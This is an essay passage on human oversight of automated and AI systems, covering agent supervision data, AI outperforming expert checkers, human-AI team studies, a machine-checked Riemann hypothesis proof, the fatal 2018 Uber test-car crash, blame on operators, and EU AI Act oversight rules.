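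The interruption rate also doesn't show how many mistakes people missed. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions with a tool are probably not typical of those who start using it. Anthropic's own staff intervened less over time, falling from 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less can therefore be a reasonable response to a better agent.

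Endsley wanted AI systems to recognise when a situation was beyond them and ask for help. Claude Code does some of this. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Users then have fewer problems to notice themselves, provided that the agent asks at the right moments, which Anthropic did not establish.

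Interruptions also restore some of the trial and error that Wiener thought automation would take away. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so most users got frequent chances to change course. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes at the beginning of 2026, although that figure had nearly doubled in three months. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built and judged only 0.8 per cent of them irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and mistakes among the rest can be undone only if somebody notices them in time.

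Supervisors who stop approving every step of an agent's work have less to do at each moment, but they need to recognise when a plan is starting to go wrong. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. This gives them plenty of practice at directing an agent, but may not preserve their skill at writing code. They also remain responsible for actions they no longer approve individually.

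### When the machine is better than its supervisor

Some supervisors now check work that they could not have done as well themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer. The problems required known techniques rather than great originality, and their answers were easy to verify but hard to guess.

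OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of about $2.30 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found that the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors and Astra had been right.

An invented example shows how a supervisor should interpret such disagreements. Suppose a machine gets 2 per cent of calculations wrong and a physicist gets 6 per cent. Their mistakes are unrelated, and they never arrive at the same wrong answer. The table shows the results if both do the same 1,000 calculations.

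| | Number of calculations |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 921 |
| They disagree and the machine is right | 59 |
| They disagree and the physicist is right | 19 |
| They disagree and both are wrong | 1 |

A physicist who always overrules the machine raises the number of errors from 20 to 60. But if the physicist rechecks every disagreement instead, the 79 cases to recheck include all 20 of the machine's errors. Someone weaker than the machine can therefore find its mistakes, as long as they don't assume that a disagreement proves the machine wrong. The specialists in *TheoPhysEval* found their own mistakes when they rechecked.

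This method is expensive. At one day per calculation, the physicist would work for 1,000 days to find 20 errors, or 50 days for each, in answers that cost a few dollars apiece. It also fails when the physicist and the AI make the same mistake, for example by relying on the same flawed paper.

Finding errors by reading through the machine's work takes less effort, but gets harder as machines improve. According to Chandra and colleagues, some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. Two models, for instance, applied formulas for five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors. In one case it took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of using the data the problem specified. A supervisor of better models has fewer errors to find, but needs more competence or patience to find each one.

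Physicists also have to decide what to calculate. Based on experience and conversations rather than measurement, Chandra and colleagues think that agents still lack good taste in problems and are poor at switching to a more promising question when the original proves too hard. If they are right, choosing problems is replacing calculation as the skill physicists most need. However, supervisors used to give new researchers problems like those in the collection as first projects. Chandra and colleagues now consider this appropriate only when the purpose is purely to learn, so the field may have to find other ways to train people who can check the machines.

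### Whether human review improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed greater gains.

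Two of the tasks show why it matters whether the people or the AI are better at the work. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) discusses one in which people looked for fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The people corrected some of the AI's mistakes, but more often they overruled it when it was right. In a bird identification task, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. People who knew more about birds than the AI did could apparently also tell when to rely on it.

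These experiments predate today's models. As AI gets better at a task, more supervisors will be in the same position as the people who checked hotel reviews.

A large medical study found the opposite. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. People and AI made systematically different errors, which tended to cancel out.

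If three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and two of the judges add nothing. In *TheoPhysEval*, the other models would also have added nothing. Astra had solved every problem that any of them solved, so asking them could not have corrected its one failure.

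The two bodies of evidence also concern different arrangements. In many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person saw the AI's answer and then decided, so the result depended on knowing when to overrule it. The medical study combined separate diagnoses, so no doctor had to decide whether to overrule the AI. Human review is therefore more likely to help if people answer before they see the machine's answer and a sensible rule combines the two. Doctors working this way need as much competence as before and have no less work, because each still has to diagnose the patient. Responsibility may become less clear, since the final diagnosis may not be the one any particular doctor gave.

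### A proof that nobody had to read

The strongest counterexample to the idea that better machines need more capable supervisors comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper for mathematicians to read.

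Reading the proof at one line every ten seconds, without stopping to think, would take a person nearly 24 years of full-time work. A computer can check it faster because a formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that people could in theory check such a proof by hand, but that the number of steps makes this impractical. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the first day's checks, which he ran with the help of Claude Code. One independent program checked the entire proof in about 28 minutes.

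The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that it had met:

1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
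4. The proof is valid.

Computers could test the last three, although people had to write the checking programs and decide which to trust. Lean had recently had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof, so the communities used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these have been formally proven never to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

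The first condition needed human judgement. The Riemann hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. No program can establish that a formal version has the meaning mathematicians intend. If its author forgot to exclude those numbers, the statement would be false, so no valid proof could exist and the mistake would come to light. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. For instance, "every zero with a real part greater than 1 has a real part of ½" is true only because there are no such zeros. A checker would accept a short proof of it, but the proof would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

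People had done this work before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined the library's version. The release also proved results about relatives of the zeta function, but used its own statements for those. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that people have to read and shows that changing one inequality in some of them would let in zeros that violate the claim.

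Such reading is necessary in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code was only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could have wrongly concluded that its main theorem had been checked. Even so, three papers that OpenAI has since retracted because of a sign error had no Lean code.

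Machine checking greatly reduces the work of reviewing a proof. Reviewers need to understand the statement being proved and the checking process rather than the whole argument, and a few experts can do this for everyone else. These experts also take on responsibility, since the Lean and Mathlib communities put their names to the certificate. The method is spreading to ordinary research. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

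Checking a proof is easier than understanding it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. Mathematicians who want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true still have a great deal of work to do, and 17 million lines of code are hard to start from. But nobody has to do that work to find out whether the proof is correct.

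### Why most work has no such checker

A checker like Lean needs a precise statement of the goal and agreed rules for what counts as a valid step. The statement also has to contain everything that matters. A theorem meets these conditions because its truth doesn't depend on what happens after someone proves it. Wiener's bottle factory doesn't meet them all, because a program could prove that a production plan fills every order the owner has entered, but not that customers will still want the bottles next month.

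Even physics, which is highly mathematical, meets the conditions only in part. *PHYRD* (2026), a test of whether AI can reproduce and extend research in theoretical physics, warns that an argument may be invalid even if its code runs and its numbers match the expected answer. Someone also has to examine the assumptions behind the formulas and check whether a calculation supports the general conclusion drawn from it.

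Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's work in law, medicine and finance may take considerable effort. A program can confirm that every case cited in a legal brief exists, but a lawyer has to judge whether those cases support the argument. An opponent may also raise a point that neither the lawyer nor the AI considered. The lawyer may save time on drafting but still needs the competence to assess the argument and is responsible for it in court.

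AI agents are easier to supervise in programming than in most other jobs because developers can run a program and see whether it works. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try. For some programs, engineers can prove that the code meets a formal specification for every possible input.

Someone then has to get the specification right. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of customers, and specifies only that the names must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a computer can prove that it does. The developer can rule this out by adding that the output must contain exactly the same names as the input. A proof would then guarantee a complete list in alphabetical order, but the sales team who asked for it may have wanted the newest customers first.

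## Responsibility and rules that require human oversight

Someone has to answer for a machine's work even if nobody could check all of it. Wiener suspected that some people liked automation because they hoped to avoid this responsibility. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he compared this use of machines to older ways of escaping responsibility for a terrible decision. Castaways draw lots to choose whom to eat first. An army loads some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks so each soldier can believe another fired the fatal shot. People can get similar relief from a machine they can't fully understand but credit with "a presumed objectivity". Wiener expected the official who started the next atomic war to ease his conscience this way.

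In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener warned that people who throw their responsibility onto a machine will "find it coming back seated on the whirlwind". He thought someone who understood the danger might still let a machine choose, but would accept full responsibility for the choice.

Wiener was writing about the people who give the orders. They can also shift the blame to the person they employ to watch the machine, whose responsibility can grow while their control shrinks. Suppose an official decides 20 benefit claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. Her office then buys a program that drafts the decisions, and she has to approve 400 a day. She now has 72 seconds for each claim and is responsible for twenty times as many. If the office wrongly refuses someone, her signature is on the letter, even though the program drafted the refusal and her managers decided how little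 time she had to check it.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

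| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looked down. |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her. |
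| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. There was no longer room to steer around her. |
| 1 | Vasquez looked up. |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour. |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet the company trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators routinely encountered real pedestrians doing this.

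Uber was also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, even though hard braking might have made the crash less severe. Vasquez got her alert a fifth of a second before the impact.

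The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The standard braking avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

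Without it, the car depended on Vasquez. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

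Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. After a new tablet made recording easier, it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would probably have noticed a colleague watching television. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones in less than a year. Vasquez, who was not one of them, had completed the route 73 times with the system driving and had recently received a reward for her performance.

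The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs. Uber later brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay.

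Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county to decide whether to charge anyone. Sheila Polk (2019), that county's attorney, replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She returned the rest of the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

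Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another, on the passenger seat. Vasquez had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no sign of this. In none of these accounts was she watching the road. Her lawyers also argued that Uber should share the blame, because with only one employee in the car a crash was bound to happen eventually.

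### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. People hold the nearest operator responsible for a failure that the operator had only limited control over. The designers and managers who had at least as much control are further away and harder to see.

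Elish traces the pattern through earlier accidents. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off the backup cooling pumps because misleading readings suggested there was too much water. Newspapers reported human error, and one story mentioned the poor design of control rooms only in its last lines. In aviation, US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish points out that if the takeover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

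The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while the machine indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they had no way of knowing about the fault, and because the public heard of it only after investigators had traced it to the manufacturer. The French appeal court that convicted Air France and Airbus in 2026 also blamed the companies, though by then the pilots had been in the headlines for years.

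Elish wrote about Tempe before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and the final report makes the case less clear-cut. It is fair to blame Vasquez. Her control was not very limited, since she could have stopped the car by braking. She knew that Uber banned phones, and the car had a safety operator because the system was experimental. Mackworth's volunteers missed signals while trying to see them, whereas Vasquez chose to stream a television show. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but it also described her longest look away from the road as deliberate.

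That doesn't reduce Uber's share of the responsibility, because a lapse that each operator could have avoided may still be predictable across a whole fleet. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe. If all of them were on the road and each operator watched it 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, there would be a one-in-three chance at any moment that at least one operator wasn't watching. Vasquez was responsible only for her own attention, while Uber was responsible for a system that could kill someone whenever an operator looked down, and it had removed several of the protections against this. Elish's idea describes the legal outcome well, since the only person punished was the one in the driver's seat, and it would be misleading only if it implied that Vasquez did nothing wrong.

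### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

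- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities.

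The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, and identify any that the deployer, the organisation using it, should put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This puts some of the responsibility back on organisations. An office that gave its reviewer 72 seconds a claim and discouraged her from disagreeing with the program would struggle to show that she had adequate support or authority.

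But Article 14's list mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, and people don't always do what they can. Although the Act largely leaves cars to separate rules, Vasquez would have met much of what the list requires. She had at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and could take control at any time by steering or braking. Being aware of automation bias isn't much of a safeguard either. The students in Skitka's flying experiment knew that their computer aid could be wrong, and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

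These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. For those embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain both Article 14 and the deployer's duties, so it will be some time before anyone can judge how well the rules work.

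### Who should have to prove that oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that most assume abilities people have not shown. Officials often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override it when it is right. Green thought such policies could even do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. If the algorithm then fails, the agency and the supplier can avoid responsibility by blaming the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. Wiener gave the blanks issued to a firing squad as another example of avoiding responsibility.

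Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a particular kind of decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. The benefits office might test its oversight by putting known errors among the 400 drafts and counting how many the official caught.

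A strict test under Green's proposal could keep out a program that makes fewer mistakes than officials do, because officials who decide without an algorithm don't have to prove that they decide well. Green's demand is easiest to defend where an agency relies on human review to justify an algorithm that would otherwise be unacceptable, since that justification fails if the review doesn't work.

Two trials published in 2025 show why evidence is needed for each use. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Making the AI fairer helped more than relying on people to correct it, although the participants' own biases still affected their decisions.

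The other trial, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, took place in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers randomly gave or withheld an algorithm's recommendations when a judge was deciding whether to require cash bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. Neither trial directly tested a legal duty of oversight by comparing organisations with and without one.

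Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain circumstances missing from the program's data, and to hear reasons from an official who can change the decision. Many people would find it degrading to have a machine settle something important about their lives with nobody prepared to listen. A court or a newspaper can also question a named official, and an official can feel ashamed of a decision, which a program can't. These are good reasons for human review even where it doesn't reduce the average number of errors, but they don't justify review by the official with 72 seconds a claim, who has no time to listen.

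An appeal may serve these purposes better than a quick look at every case. Suppose a program refuses 10,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If 60 per cent of the people it wrongly refused appeal, and 5 per cent of the others do, officials receive 555 appeals, of which 60 should succeed. About one in nine of the cases they review is a mistake, instead of one in a hundred, and the claimants bring information the program never had. With fewer cases, the officials can spend much longer on each. But 40 people who deserved the money never appeal, perhaps because they are ill or don't know that they can. Appeals also miss payments made by mistake, since nobody appeals against receiving one.
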